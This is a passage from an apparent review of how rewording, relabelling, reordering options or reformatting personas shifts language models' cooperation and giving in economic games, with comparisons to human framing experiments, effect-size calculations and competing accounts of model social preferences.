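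An order bias could make this test's results misleading. A model that always picked the first option would score about 30 degrees and count as prosocial if the options were in the order the paper prints them, but would score about 15 and count as individualist if the order were reversed. A model that chose at random would score around 23 degrees, almost exactly on the boundary between the two types. All the models' average scores fell between 8 and 37 degrees, the range of the most common human scores. These three strategies would also score within that range even though they ignore the payoffs, so scores in the human range are poor evidence of human-like preferences.

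The drop after reversal is consistent with a bias towards early options, and GPT-5.4's rise is consistent with a bias towards later ones. The options are also numbered from 1 to 9, so some models may favour certain numbers rather than positions.

Saponara and colleagues also compared two system prompts. The "blinded" prompt makes the model a participant in an experiment and asks for the choice it most prefers. The "unblinded" prompt reveals the experiment's purpose by making the model "an expert in predicting human decision-making" and asking which option a participant would prefer. Psychologists usually hide an experiment's purpose so that participants don't change their behavior to suit it. Hiding it from a model may distort the results, because the model may make different assumptions about the missing context in different conditions.

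Scores were higher on average under the unblinded prompt, though most models' scores changed only a little. GPT-5.4's score changed a lot, and with the options in their standard order, it went from self-interested under the blinded prompt to prosocial under the unblinded one.

Predicting a choice is a different task from making one, so this doesn't violate description invariance. GPT-5.4 may be predicting that people will share, which would be reasonable because the two most common scores among the human participants, 35 and 37 degrees, are both prosocial. To isolate the effect of revealing the purpose, the researchers would have to tell the model what the test measures while keeping it in the role of participant.

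Changing the labels had little effect on the same models in the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking 75% of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passing. Saponara and colleagues swapped X and Y, the letters for taking and passing, and report that the results held up. Many of the models' choices in this game were close to certain, so a slight bias toward one letter was unlikely to change them.

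### Neutral letters and random order

Letters can also carry meaning, as C and D did in Lorè and Heydari's cover-story experiment. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, used F and J to avoid such associations. They had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games. In the prisoner's dilemma, J meant cooperation and F defection, and GPT-4 never cooperated again after an opponent had defected once. These models are old, so the results are now of historical interest.

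To check whether the prompt had caused GPT-4's unforgiving play, Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, replaced F and J with numbers or other letters, and called the payoffs points, dollars or coins. GPT-4 remained just as unforgiving. This is good evidence that the labels didn't cause the behavior, but weaker evidence that they had no influence at all. The experiment ran at a temperature of 0, where the model gives its most probable answer, so a bias that lowered the probability of defection from 95% to 70% would not have changed its choices.

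Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, built randomisation into the main experiment, which covers 25 models and 38 games. It works at two levels:

- For each trial, the software draws one of six letter pairs: J and F, Q and X, R and H, Y and W, T and N, or P and M.
- In each round, it also randomises which option comes first.

Over many trials, a bias toward one letter or toward the first-listed option should then add equally to defection and cooperation. One passage in the supplement implies that the letter for cooperation could change between rounds of the same game. If it did, a model given a history of earlier moves by letter could easily misidentify its opponent's moves, and some of the recorded defections might be mistakes.

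Cooperation rates still differed enormously between models.

| Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% |

Letters and positions can't have produced this range. With full counterbalancing, a model that let them decide everything would score 50%. If they decide a share b of a model's choices between two options, its cooperation rate has to lie between b/2 and 1 − b/2. GPT-5 Nano's 1.5% therefore means that they decided at most 3% of its choices. (The paper presents these rates as results for the prisoner's dilemma in one place and for ten cooperation games in another. Some of the ten ask for a number, so this limit applies only to the games with two options.)

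Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate allows for a larger bias, but it cooperated at least 99% of the time in the first round, so its bias in that round could be at most about 2%. A counterbalanced bias moves every model's rate towards 50%, so it would make the difference between these two models look smaller.

Rates near the middle are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o Mini scored about what a model choosing entirely by letter would score. They may well have been responding to their opponents, but checking that requires separate rates for each letter and position, not just the averages.

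The models also faced different opponents. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, play both each other and fixed strategies such as tit for tat. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. This could explain some of the smaller differences in the table, but not the one between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, including the first, when neither model had yet seen an opponent's move.

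Affonso attributes the differences between models to how their developers trained them. Randomising the action letters makes this more plausible by ruling out a preference for particular letters, but every trial used the same prompt template, with the rules first, then the history, then the question. Affonso preregistered versions with cover stories, stated goals and personalities but didn't run them at scale. Cooperation rates across the 25 models span 70 percentage points, which is less than the drop in GPT-5.2's cooperation when Ye and colleagues rewrote its persona as a bulleted list. The models might therefore rank differently under another template.

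### When A always means cooperation

Some recent experiments still tie cooperation to one letter. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small open-weight models played ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight. In half of the games, each player sent the other a non-binding one-sentence message, known as cheap talk, before every round. In all four games, mutual cooperation meant that both players chose A.

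The main finding is that models changed their action from one round to the next less often with messages (18.9% of the time) than without them (63.8%). This measure counts a change from A to B the same as one from B to A, so it doesn't depend on which letter means cooperation.

The fact that A was always the cooperative action matters more for another result from Lorè and colleagues. Messages raised the share of A choices by between 18 and 23 percentage points, depending on the game. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B changed their action more than 90% of the time, so they chose the two letters about equally often. A model that stops alternating may settle on A because A is cooperative, or because two players who both keep choosing A earn more than two who keep alternating together. But it may also have a preference for the letter, as Llama 3.1 70B did. The rise was similar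 in games with very different incentives, which fits both a letter preference and a tendency to choose the best joint result. If Lorè and colleagues repeated half of the games with B as the cooperative action, a preference for A would lower cooperation in that half instead of raising it.

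## How large the effects are, and how they compare with people

Measured shifts range from zero to 100 percentage points. The table gives them in points of cooperation unless a row names another unit. "None known" means no published experiment appears to have run the test.

| Change in the description | Kind of change | Models | Smallest shift | Largest shift | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
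| "Steal" instead of "boost" (Capraro and Vanzo) | Re-description | None known | – | – | +24.5 points of generous choices |
| "Community" instead of "Wall Street" or a similar name | Re-description | None known | – | – | −8.9 to +34.6 (+10.7 and +18.5 in the two largest experiments) |
| Business competition instead of a plain game (Engel and colleagues) | Social information | 2, from 2023 | −20 (GPT-3.5) | −58 (GPT-4) | −17 |
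| Friends instead of chief executives (Lorè and Heydari) | Social information and goal | 3, from 2023 | +23 (GPT-3.5) | +99 (GPT-4) | None known |
| Neutral identifiers instead of "king" and "peasant" (Borah) | Re-description | 2 | 0 | 0 | None known |
| Currency trade instead of a dictator game (Cook and colleagues) | Social information | 7 | 0 (Gemma 3) | About −50 points of the pot (OLMo 2) | None known |
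| Two accounts of a survival vote (Wang and Zhang) | Mostly re-description | 82 | +10 points choosing B (DeepSeek family) | +100 (Mistral family) | None known |
| Sentence presenting a pre-filled number (Montero-Porras and colleagues) | Mostly re-description | 7 | 0 (Gemma 4) | Almost 100 points of pull (Llama 3.3) | None known |
| "Exploit" and "cooperate fairly" as labels (Ye and colleagues) | Re-description with moral content | 4 | +0.8 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | +19.3 (GPT-5.2) | None known in this game |
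| Persona as bullets instead of prose (Ye and colleagues) | Re-description | 4 | −1.3 (DeepSeek V3.2) | −77.7 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | None known |
| Different display of earlier rounds (Ye and colleagues) | Re-description | 4 | 1.0 (DeepSeek V3.2) | 13.8 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | None known |
| Payoffs multiplied by a constant (Han and colleagues) | Re-description | 5 | 8.1 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 63.6 (Grok 4.20) | None known for points |
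| Options in the opposite order (Bin Tareaf) | Re-description | 12 | None detectable (several models) | −58 (Qwen3-14B) | No significant effect in Capraro and Vanzo's dictator game |

Only the row on business competition compares models and people under the same pair of descriptions. The last two columns also measure different things, because a "largest shift" comes from the most extreme of several models, while each human figure averages over everyone in an experiment. The median shift is a fairer guide. Bullets lowered cooperation by a median of about 55 points across four models, whereas moral labels raised it by a median of 1.5.

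### Why a model is not a sample of people

Researchers use significance tests on human subjects to judge whether other people from the same population would probably show the same difference. With repeated runs of one model, they can judge only whether more runs of that model, with the same two prompts, would show it. Adding runs makes that judgment more certain but provides no evidence about other models or other wordings. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models tested, which was four in Ye and colleagues' study.

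Counting individual choices makes the problem worse. Under each persona layout, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 30 ten-round games, making 600 choices in total. If those choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 75-point gap between prose and bullets would run from about 72 to 79 points. The published interval, which treats each game as one observation, runs from 62 to 88. Choices within a game depend heavily on each other, so the 600 choices provide about as much information as 40 independent ones.

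Small changes in wording also affect people's and models' average behavior differently. In a group of people, some are close to switching and others are far from it, so a slightly friendlier description changes a few minds and moves the average a little. A single model at a temperature near 0 almost always gives its most likely answer, so its behavior changes only when a different answer becomes the most likely. If a new description lowers the probability the model assigns to cooperating from 95% to 55%, the model still cooperates almost every time. If the next one lowers it from 55% to 45%, the model defects almost every time, even though the change in probability is smaller. At higher temperatures, the model's choices vary more, but a model that is nearly certain of its answer still gives it almost every time.

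Averages over models can also hide how much each model changes. The moral labels raised cooperation in three models and lowered it in the fourth, for an average rise of 3.3 points, but the average size of the change in either direction was 7.8 points. Averages over people have the same problem, and it is harder to fix because most framing experiments show each person only one description. If a name made 30 people more cooperative and 20 less, the experimenter would see only a net change of 10. Researchers can measure each model's shift separately because a model can answer both prompts many times.

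### From percentage points to a standard effect size

A gap of 10 points means more near 0 or 100% than it does in the middle. A rise from 50% to 60% leaves behaviour much as it was, while a rise from 0% to 10% means that something has begun to happen that never happened before. Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, takes this into account by converting each proportion to an angle:

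h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂).

By convention, a Cohen's h of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its choices with the prose persona and 23.0% with bullets. With angles in radians, h is 2 arcsin(√0.982) − 2 arcsin(√0.230) = 2.87 − 1.00 = 1.87, more than twice the threshold for a large effect. The same formula gives these values for three results from earlier experiments.

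| Comparison | Rates | Gap | h (size only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain game and competition | 99.5% and 41.2% | 58.3 points | 1.61 |
| People, plain game and competition | 74.3% and 57.3% | 17.0 points | 0.36 |
| People, "steal" and "boost" | 29.5% and 5.0% | 24.5 points | 0.70 |

GPT-4's response to the competition story was 3.4 times the human one in percentage points and about 4.5 times in h. The ratio is larger in h because GPT-4 started so close to 100%, and h gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. This weighting can exaggerate small changes, since a change from 0% to 1% gives the same h as one from 50% to 60%, about 0.2. Models' rates are often near 0% or 100%, so h is best read beside the two rates being compared. Using h also doesn't correct for differences between the experiments, and here GPT-4 played ten rounds while the people played one.

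Cohen's d, another common measure, is less suitable for comparing models with people. It divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual results. In their first paper, Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, playing against a strategy that always cooperates, earned 1.46 points a round more with the persona in a table than in bullets. They give a d of 2.30, so the spread between runs was about 0.63 points. That spread reflects chance in the sampling, whereas the spread among people reflects differences between individuals. The experimenter can reduce the chance variation by lowering the temperature, which could raise d even if the 1.46-point difference stayed the same.

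### An audit of twelve small models

Bin Tareaf's audit, from August 2026, covers more games and more kinds of change than the other experiments. He ran twelve open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card. Eleven have between roughly 4 and 32 billion parameters and answered without deliberating first, and the twelfth is a small reasoning model that completed only part of the programme. They played five kinds of game:

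- a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0
- a ten-round public goods game, with and without the option to punish other players
- one-shot bargaining games, including the dictator game
- a game of asking for between 11 and 20 points, with a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player
- a naming game, in which 24 agents meet in random pairs and try to settle on one name

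Bin Tareaf changed one thing at a time and compared the results with a baseline. At the representation level, he put the persona in bullets or a table, turned the history into prose, added summary statistics, reversed the order of the actions, or gave the agents names instead of letters. At the design level, he gave the agents a selfish or prosocial persona, used moral or risk language, told them to reason step by step, shortened their memory, or changed the group size.

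| Kind of change | Comparisons with a significant shift | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design-level | 56 of 111 | 50% |
| Representation-level | 8 of 71 | 11% |

These counts come from the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the naming game. They contain no evidence about the dictator game, because the bargaining games had only two runs for each changed version, too few for a test.

Bin Tareaf concludes that the models' responses are mostly defensible reactions to content and less often indefensible reactions to form. But a few of the reactions to form were very large. Reversing the two actions lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and 40 in Llama 3.1. When the persona was put in a table, Phi-3 never settled on a shared name, though it had done so in 90% of baseline runs.

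The 11% share may be too high or too low. Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which every run gave the same result, because they allow no test. Counting them as "no change" would lower both shares. But he ran each changed version only ten times and corrected for many comparisons. A model that settled on a name in all 30 baseline runs would usually have to fail to do so in about four of the ten changed runs before the test detected a difference. The test could easily have missed smaller shifts at either level.

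The audit also compares how the models and people play, but not how wording affects them. A model counted as matching people if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between their averages fell within a margin fixed in advance, such as 5 percentage points for dictator giving. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can result from too little data. Eight of eleven models matched people's first contribution to the public good, but none matched their last contribution or their dictator giving. In the prisoner's dilemma, people's average cooperation ranges from about 20 to 50% across studies, while every model's rate was above 70% or below 10%. A framing effect in these models therefore starts from a different baseline than it would in people, which is another reason to report the rates as well as the gap between them.

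### Why layout mattered more in one experiment

In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, changing prose to bullets or a table shifted cooperation significantly in seven of eight comparisons, sometimes by more than 70 points. The other study's rate was much lower, at 8 of 71, partly because it counted persona layout together with history displays, agent names and action order. Ye and colleagues also found small effects for history displays. Their tests were more sensitive too, with 30 runs per version and fewer comparisons to correct for, so even DeepSeek's drop of 1.3 points is among the seven.

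The researchers also differ on moral and risk language, which Bin Tareaf treats as a design-level change because it adds a judgement about the actions, and which Ye and colleagues treat as representation. Moving this language to the other category would change the audit's shares, but it wouldn't explain the gap in persona layout, which both count as representation.

The choice of models could explain much of that gap. The two sets have no model in common, and even among the four models Ye and colleagues tested, the effect of bullets ranged from 1 to 78 points. Small open-weight models may respond less to layout than GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or those two may be unusual.

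The personas also differed. The one whose layout changed in the audit had neutral content, while the one in the other experiment told the model to maximise its payoff and look for exploitable patterns. If bullets make a model follow its persona more strictly, they should matter a lot when the persona contains a competitive goal and little when it contains nothing relevant to the game. Two results offer some support. In the audit, a self-interested persona removed cooperation entirely in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), giving four small models a persona changed how often they reached a given outcome by up to 90 points. But these results show the effect of a persona's content or presence, not its layout.

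A goal in the persona can't be the whole explanation. In the audit, putting a neutral persona in a table raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions by 21% of its endowment and ended name-sharing in Phi-3. Moving the payoff-maximising persona from prose to bullets barely changed DeepSeek V3.2's play. The most likely explanation is that layout affects some models and that its effect is larger when the persona includes a goal. Researchers could test this by giving both sets of models a neutral and a competitive persona, each in all three layouts.

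### Are reasoning models steadier?

The best evidence on the size of these effects in models and people comes from gambling, not from games with another player. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices between pairs of lotteries. One choice was between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. The researchers reversed the order of the options, turned gains into losses, and had the models answer with no explanation, a short one or a mathematical one.

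The order of the options had almost no effect on reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but strongly affected conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Open-weight models allowed a closer comparison, because some come in versions with and without training in mathematical reasoning. The versions with this training consistently behaved like the reasoning models. Asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation didn't have the same benefit, and often made its choices less rational than asking for a one-sentence explanation.

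People were much closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones in how they responded to order and to gain or loss framing. Individual people may have been less steady than this suggests, because Ge and colleagues compare the share of people choosing an option under each version, and switches in opposite directions cancel out.

Their test of gains and losses also isn't a test of description invariance, because losing 5,000 is a different outcome from winning it. A player scores as fully consistent only if the preferred option reverses when gains become losses. Someone who dislikes risk might choose a certain 3,500 over an 80% chance of winning 5,000, and also choose a certain loss of 3,500 over an 80% chance of losing 5,000. Those choices are coherent but score as completely inconsistent. Only the result on order is relevant to wording.

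The gamble above is worth 4,000 on average and the certain option 3,500, so a model that calculates these values gets the same answer whichever option comes first. No such calculation determines how much to give a stranger in a dictator game. Reasoning might make a model's choices in a game more consistent by helping it notice that two descriptions have the same payoffs, but it could also increase the story's influence on those choices.

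Evidence from games is mixed on whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to wording and presentation. In Sobotka and colleagues' experiment, models that reasoned first mostly lost their preference for one action letter. In Wang and Zhang's survival vote, the shift between prompts was also much smaller with visible reasoning. But o1-mini, a reasoning model, free-rode much less when a story replaced the plain rules. GPT-5.2, which can also reason at length, responded strongly to the layout of its persona, though it may have reasoned little in that experiment. Reasoning can also change the choice itself. In Bin Tareaf's audit, telling Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points.

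### Where models shift more than people, and where they shift less

The competition story changed GPT-4's choices more than people's, even in the first round alone, while GPT-3.5's drop was about as large as the human one. Both models are from 2023. Option order also seems to affect some models more than people. Qwen3-14B dropped 58 points when the order was reversed, whereas Capraro and Vanzo found no significant effect of order on human dictators. Conversational models were also less steady than people in the lottery experiment. The games and stakes differ between these studies, so this is a reasonable inference, not the result of a matched comparison.

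Pre-filled numbers are one of the few presentation changes for which models and people can be compared in the same game. In Montero-Porras and colleagues' extraction game, the cooperative default shifted models more than people, while the selfish default shifted models less. Reasoning models may also be at least as steady as people when the order of two lotteries changes, though that is not evidence about sharing.

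Most of the effects in the table can't be compared with effects in people. Nobody seems to have tested the descriptions that economists have studied most in people, such as "take", "steal" and "Community Game", as isolated changes on current models. There is also no known human test of the changes that affect models most, such as a bulleted persona or payoffs written as fractions of a point. Running Capraro and Vanzo's experiment on current models would be an easy first step, since it needs only six verbs, two option orders and a few lines of instructions, and the human results already exist.

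## What sensitivity to wording implies about stable social preferences

Inferring social preferences from choices assumes description invariance, meaning that rewording a game without changing its payoffs doesn't change the choices. Many models violate this assumption. They may have no social preferences, or their preferences may concern words as well as payoffs. Wording might also change which situation a model recognises, or a lot of noise might obscure a stable tendency. None of these four interpretations fits all the evidence.

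### No preference to measure

Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 78 percentage points less often when its persona was written as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, and there is no basis for treating either rate as its real level of cooperation. On this view, experimenters who claim to have measured a model's preference have measured one that their prompt created.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a similar argument about cultural values in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested five models that have since been replaced, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys, with the options in ascending or descending order and the answers given as numbers or words. All five changed their answers significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries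 in the human data.

The models also compared 600 pairs of cover letters, rewritten to express opposite values such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for a rationale before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural dimensions.

Two further tests are less relevant to whether models have preferences. In one, a model's position on a few cultural dimensions poorly predicted its position on the rest, but this was also true in the human data. In the other, models were asked to answer as people from particular countries would. On average, their answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other, or 1.9 times with an optimised prompt. This shows that the models imitated people poorly, but a model with firm values of its own might do so too.

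Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. When they forced GPT-4o to favour one country in each pair, it again produced a ranking. When they added a "No preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair. They conclude that model outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

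Dictator games also force an answer, because the prompt asks for a number. But adding a neutral option changes the available answers, so GPT-4o didn't violate description invariance. Choosing the neutral option every time is also consistent. GPT-4o may be indifferent, may have slight preferences that appear only when it is forced to choose, or may have learned that valuing all lives equally is the acceptable answer.

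A strict version of the no-preference interpretation would also imply that people have no preferences, since they cooperate more when a game is called the "Community Game" and choose the selfish option less often when it is labelled "steal" than when it is labelled "don't boost". The interpretation also can't easily explain why models still differ when experimenters randomise labels and option order. Under those conditions, for example, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, three models changed their choices when the incentives changed but not when only the units did. Khan and colleagues themselves accept that values may be stable in narrower circumstances. Their argument fits particular cases, such as GPT-5.2's cooperation under a competitive persona, better than it fits language models in general.

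### Preferences about descriptions

A player who cares how an action is described can choose differently when the description changes but the payoffs don't, and still be consistent. Capraro and colleagues develop this idea in their review of language-based preferences. Standard theory assigns a utility to each outcome, such as $7 for you and $3 for the other player. A language-based theory starts with a set of sentences and assigns a utility to each complete and consistent description that can be built from them. If the sentences are only about the players' moves, the result is ordinary game theory. If they also cover what the players believe or what an action is called, utility can depend on those beliefs and names too.

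One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which Alice hates living up to low expectations. She loses 6 points if she defects when Bob is sure she will. If Bob is sure, defecting gives her at most 5 − 6 = −1 and cooperating gives her at least 0, so she cooperates. If he isn't sure, she defects because it gives her more points whatever Bob does. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which both players' beliefs are correct. If Alice were certain to defect, Bob would know it and she would rather cooperate, but if there were any chance of her cooperating, Bob couldn't be sure and she would rather defect.

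The simplest application to wording adds a moral term to the money:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + μP(a),

where P(a) is how right the player thinks action a is and μ is how much that matters to the player. This has the same form as Krupka and Weber's account of social appropriateness, but with the player's own moral judgement in place of a shared norm. Calling an action "stealing" can lower P without changing the money, π.

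The sentences that determine a player's utility can also be less detailed than the player's understanding of the world. A shopper who knows how $59.98, $59.99 and $60 differ may still care only whether a price is "under $60". For that shopper, a one-cent difference matters only between $59.99 and $60. A model might similarly treat penalties of 0.06 and 6 as different kinds of number, though no experiment has shown this.

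Without further restrictions, the theory rules out almost nothing, because any two choices become consistent if the theorist gives the two descriptions suitable utilities. Capraro and colleagues note that other models of framing can explain all the findings they review "by choosing suitable frames and utility functions", and the same is true of their own model. The theory's predictions can fail only if someone measures the value of the words separately from the choices.

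Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, tried this for people. They collected 61 sets of dictator-game instructions from 12 articles and asked GPT-4 how positive people would find three actions, on a scale from 1 to 7. Call the scores S(zero) for giving nothing, S(half) for giving half and S(all) for giving everything. The predictor is

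ΔS = S(half) − S(zero) if S(all) ≤ S(half),

ΔS = ½[S(all) + S(half)] − S(zero) otherwise.

The first case leaves out giving everything, because that costs more than giving half and sounds no better. The researchers estimated the relationship between ΔS and the rate of sharing within each article, so that differences between the articles' participants wouldn't distort the result, and then combined the estimates. On average, the percentage of participants who shared was about 8 points higher for each additional point of ΔS (coefficient 0.08, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.13).

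As an example, the table gives their scores for Capraro and Vanzo's six verbs. It uses S(all) − S(zero) because that game had no option to give half.

| Verb | Score gap | People who chose the generous option |
|---|---|---|
| boost | 2.5 | 5.0% |
| donate | 2.5 | about 12% |
| give | 3.0 | about 9% |
| demand | 3.5 | about 15% |
| take | 3.5 | about 15% |
| steal | 5.0 | 29.5% |

The scores put the verbs in nearly the right order, although GPT-4 may have seen the results in its training data. The scores are less accurate for Dreber and colleagues' experiments. In three of the four pairs of giving and taking instructions, ΔS is lower for taking. In one pair it falls from 3.65 to 2.75, which implies about 7 percentage points less sharing. Dreber and colleagues found no framing effect, and most experimenters who did find an effect of taking instructions found more generosity. A 7-point difference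 is small enough for an experiment to miss, but testing predictions like this one could refute the theory.

A similar test for models would have raters score each description and then use the scores to predict the models' choices. If the theory is right, descriptions with similar scores should not produce large shifts in choices. GPT-5.2's greater cooperation when the options were "exploit" and "cooperate fairly" would probably fit the theory. Its 75-point drop when nearly the same persona appeared in bullets probably would not fit, nor would Gemini 2.0 Flash's greater generosity with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin".

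### Recognising the experiment

Models learn from text that describes famous experiments and their results. A small change in wording could therefore have a large effect on a model's choices if it changes which experiment, or which everyday norm, the model associates with the prompt.

In September 2026, Bose's *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tested this with classic psychology experiments. Some prompts named the experiment and others presented the same task as routine work. Bose also wrote versions with the same structure but invented content, which a model was less likely to have memorised.

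One task was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it didn't. When the prompt named the experiment but used invented symbols instead of lines, the model conformed in 39.2% of trials. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

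Another task offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, described in terms of gains or losses. Without the experiment's name, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the certain outcome, and its choices differed by only 2 percentage points between the two descriptions. With the name, it chose the certain outcome 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses, a framing effect of 62 points, compared with about 50 in people. The effect was 79 points with an invented scenario, so the model wasn't just repeating a memorised answer to the textbook problem.

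If gpt-oss-120B shows a framing effect only when the experiment has a name, the effect isn't a lasting tendency of the model. Generosity in a dictator game could arise in the same way. Phi 4's appeal to game theory in Cook and colleagues' experiment would fit this explanation.

However, naming an experiment may also work as an instruction. In the conformity task, gpt-oss-120B sometimes stated the correct line and then wrote that it would follow the group. It could have done this because the word "conformity" indicated what the researcher wanted, without any memory of Asch's results. Bose suggests testing this with wrong labels but hasn't done so. A version for economic games could call a dictator game an "ultimatum game" while stating that the recipient can't refuse. If offers rose, the model would be responding to the name rather than the rules.

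Recognition didn't explain Bose's other results either. Naming the experiment made little difference to anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate. The number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers to general-knowledge questions, but almost completely determined its answers about invented quantities. The sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already invested in it, never appeared. Bose used only gpt-oss-120B for every task except conformity, and none of the tasks was an economic game.

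In economic games, recognition can't easily explain the effects of layout. Ye and colleagues paired the same prisoner's dilemma with bulleted and prose personas, so a model should have recognised the game equally well with either. The earlier results for Gemma 3 and Bin Tareaf's models also suggest that recognising a game doesn't determine how a model plays it. Recognition more plausibly explains the effects of names, cover stories and masks, which change what a game resembles.

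### A stable disposition with noise

Researchers who average over several prompts usually assume that a model has a stable tendency and that each wording adds some error. Einwiller and colleagues, for example, used ten neutral wordings to get more reliable estimates of models' preferences. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, so the average gets closer to the tendency with more wordings.

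Saponara and colleagues found some support for stable preferences in the centipede game, where players take turns either taking most of a growing pot or passing. Choices varied more between models than between the game's two possible endings, or between asking the model to play and asking it to predict a person's choice. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B took the money at almost every opportunity. GPT-5.1 always passed when the game ended with an equal split. When passing to the end would leave both players with nothing, it mostly began taking in the second half of the game.

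This stability may not reflect a stable social preference. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B both scored below 23% on a test of whether they understood the game, so they may have taken the money out of confusion. Their scores on the separate test of social values also shifted with the order of the options. When Saponara and colleagues gave the models social values taken from human participants, more prosocial values generally made them take the money less often. A model can therefore act on a preference it is given without having that preference by default.

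Running the same prompt many times doesn't remove the error from wording. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), which used questions with right answers, switching between equivalent wordings changed whether a model was right more often than rerunning one wording did. Repeated runs still matter because a researcher who takes one answer per wording could mistake chance variation for a framing effect. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variation in output to chance within a model.

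Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured both kinds of error for twelve models and ten questions about values. They repeated one prompt ten times and also varied its tone and phrasing in 30 ways. For each model and question, they calculated

(spread over repeated runs + spread over wordings) / spread between models.

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, where one answer to one wording can't reliably show how a model differs from the others. The broad pattern was still consistent, as all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on a map of cultural values were in the half associated with self-expression.

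The ratio can be misleading in economic games. If every model gave exactly half in a dictator game, the spread between models would be zero and even tiny errors would make the ratio enormous, although the models would have a stable tendency to share equally. The ratio also applies to single answers, and an average over 30 wordings is more precise. But averaging doesn't always cancel out the errors. In Nguyen and Ahmad's experiment, friendly and combative prompts tended to shift models in the same direction from the neutral prompt, so the average depends on how many prompts of each tone the researcher includes.

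### Splitting a choice into four parts

A simple model puts the competing explanations on one scale:

choice = model average + wording effect + interaction + sampling noise.

The model average is one model's average choice across all the wordings tested. The wording effect is how far a wording shifts the average choice of all the models. The interaction is the further shift specific to one model under one wording. Sampling noise is the variation between runs of the same prompt.

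| Interpretation | What should dominate |
|---|---|
| No preference | Interaction and sampling noise, with no lasting differences between model averages |
| Preferences about descriptions | The wording effect if models value words alike, or the interaction if they don't; ratings of the words should predict both |
| Recognition | The wording effect and interaction, but only for wordings that change which game or norm a model recognises |
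| Stable disposition with noise | The model average |

We can't tell which interpretation is right from the sizes of the four parts alone, because a large interaction is consistent with three of them. Ratings of the words and tests with wrong labels would help distinguish these three.

As an example of the calculation, the table gives the average offers that Cook and colleagues' regressions predict for four language models in the unmasked dictator game, as percentages of the pot. Because these are predicted averages, most of the sampling noise is already gone.

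| Model | Adviser | First person | Player A | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 | 50.3 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 34 | 47 | 38.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 | 28.7 |
| Average of the four | 23.5 | 40.8 | 47.0 | 37.1 |
| Wording effect | −13.6 | +3.7 | +9.9 | |

Phi 4's average is 50.3 and the adviser prompt lowers the average offer by 13.6, so without an interaction Phi 4 would recommend 36.7. It recommends 52, so the interaction is +15.3.

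The models' ranking by generosity changes with the prompt. Phi 4 is the most generous of the four as an adviser and in the first person, but ties for last as Player A. Mistral Small 3.2 ranks last in the first person and first as Player A, although the four models' offers as Player A are so close that some of that order may be due to chance.

The table below compares the parts by squaring each one and adding up the squares over all the offers. The first row covers these four models, and the other rows cover all ten models in the experiment.

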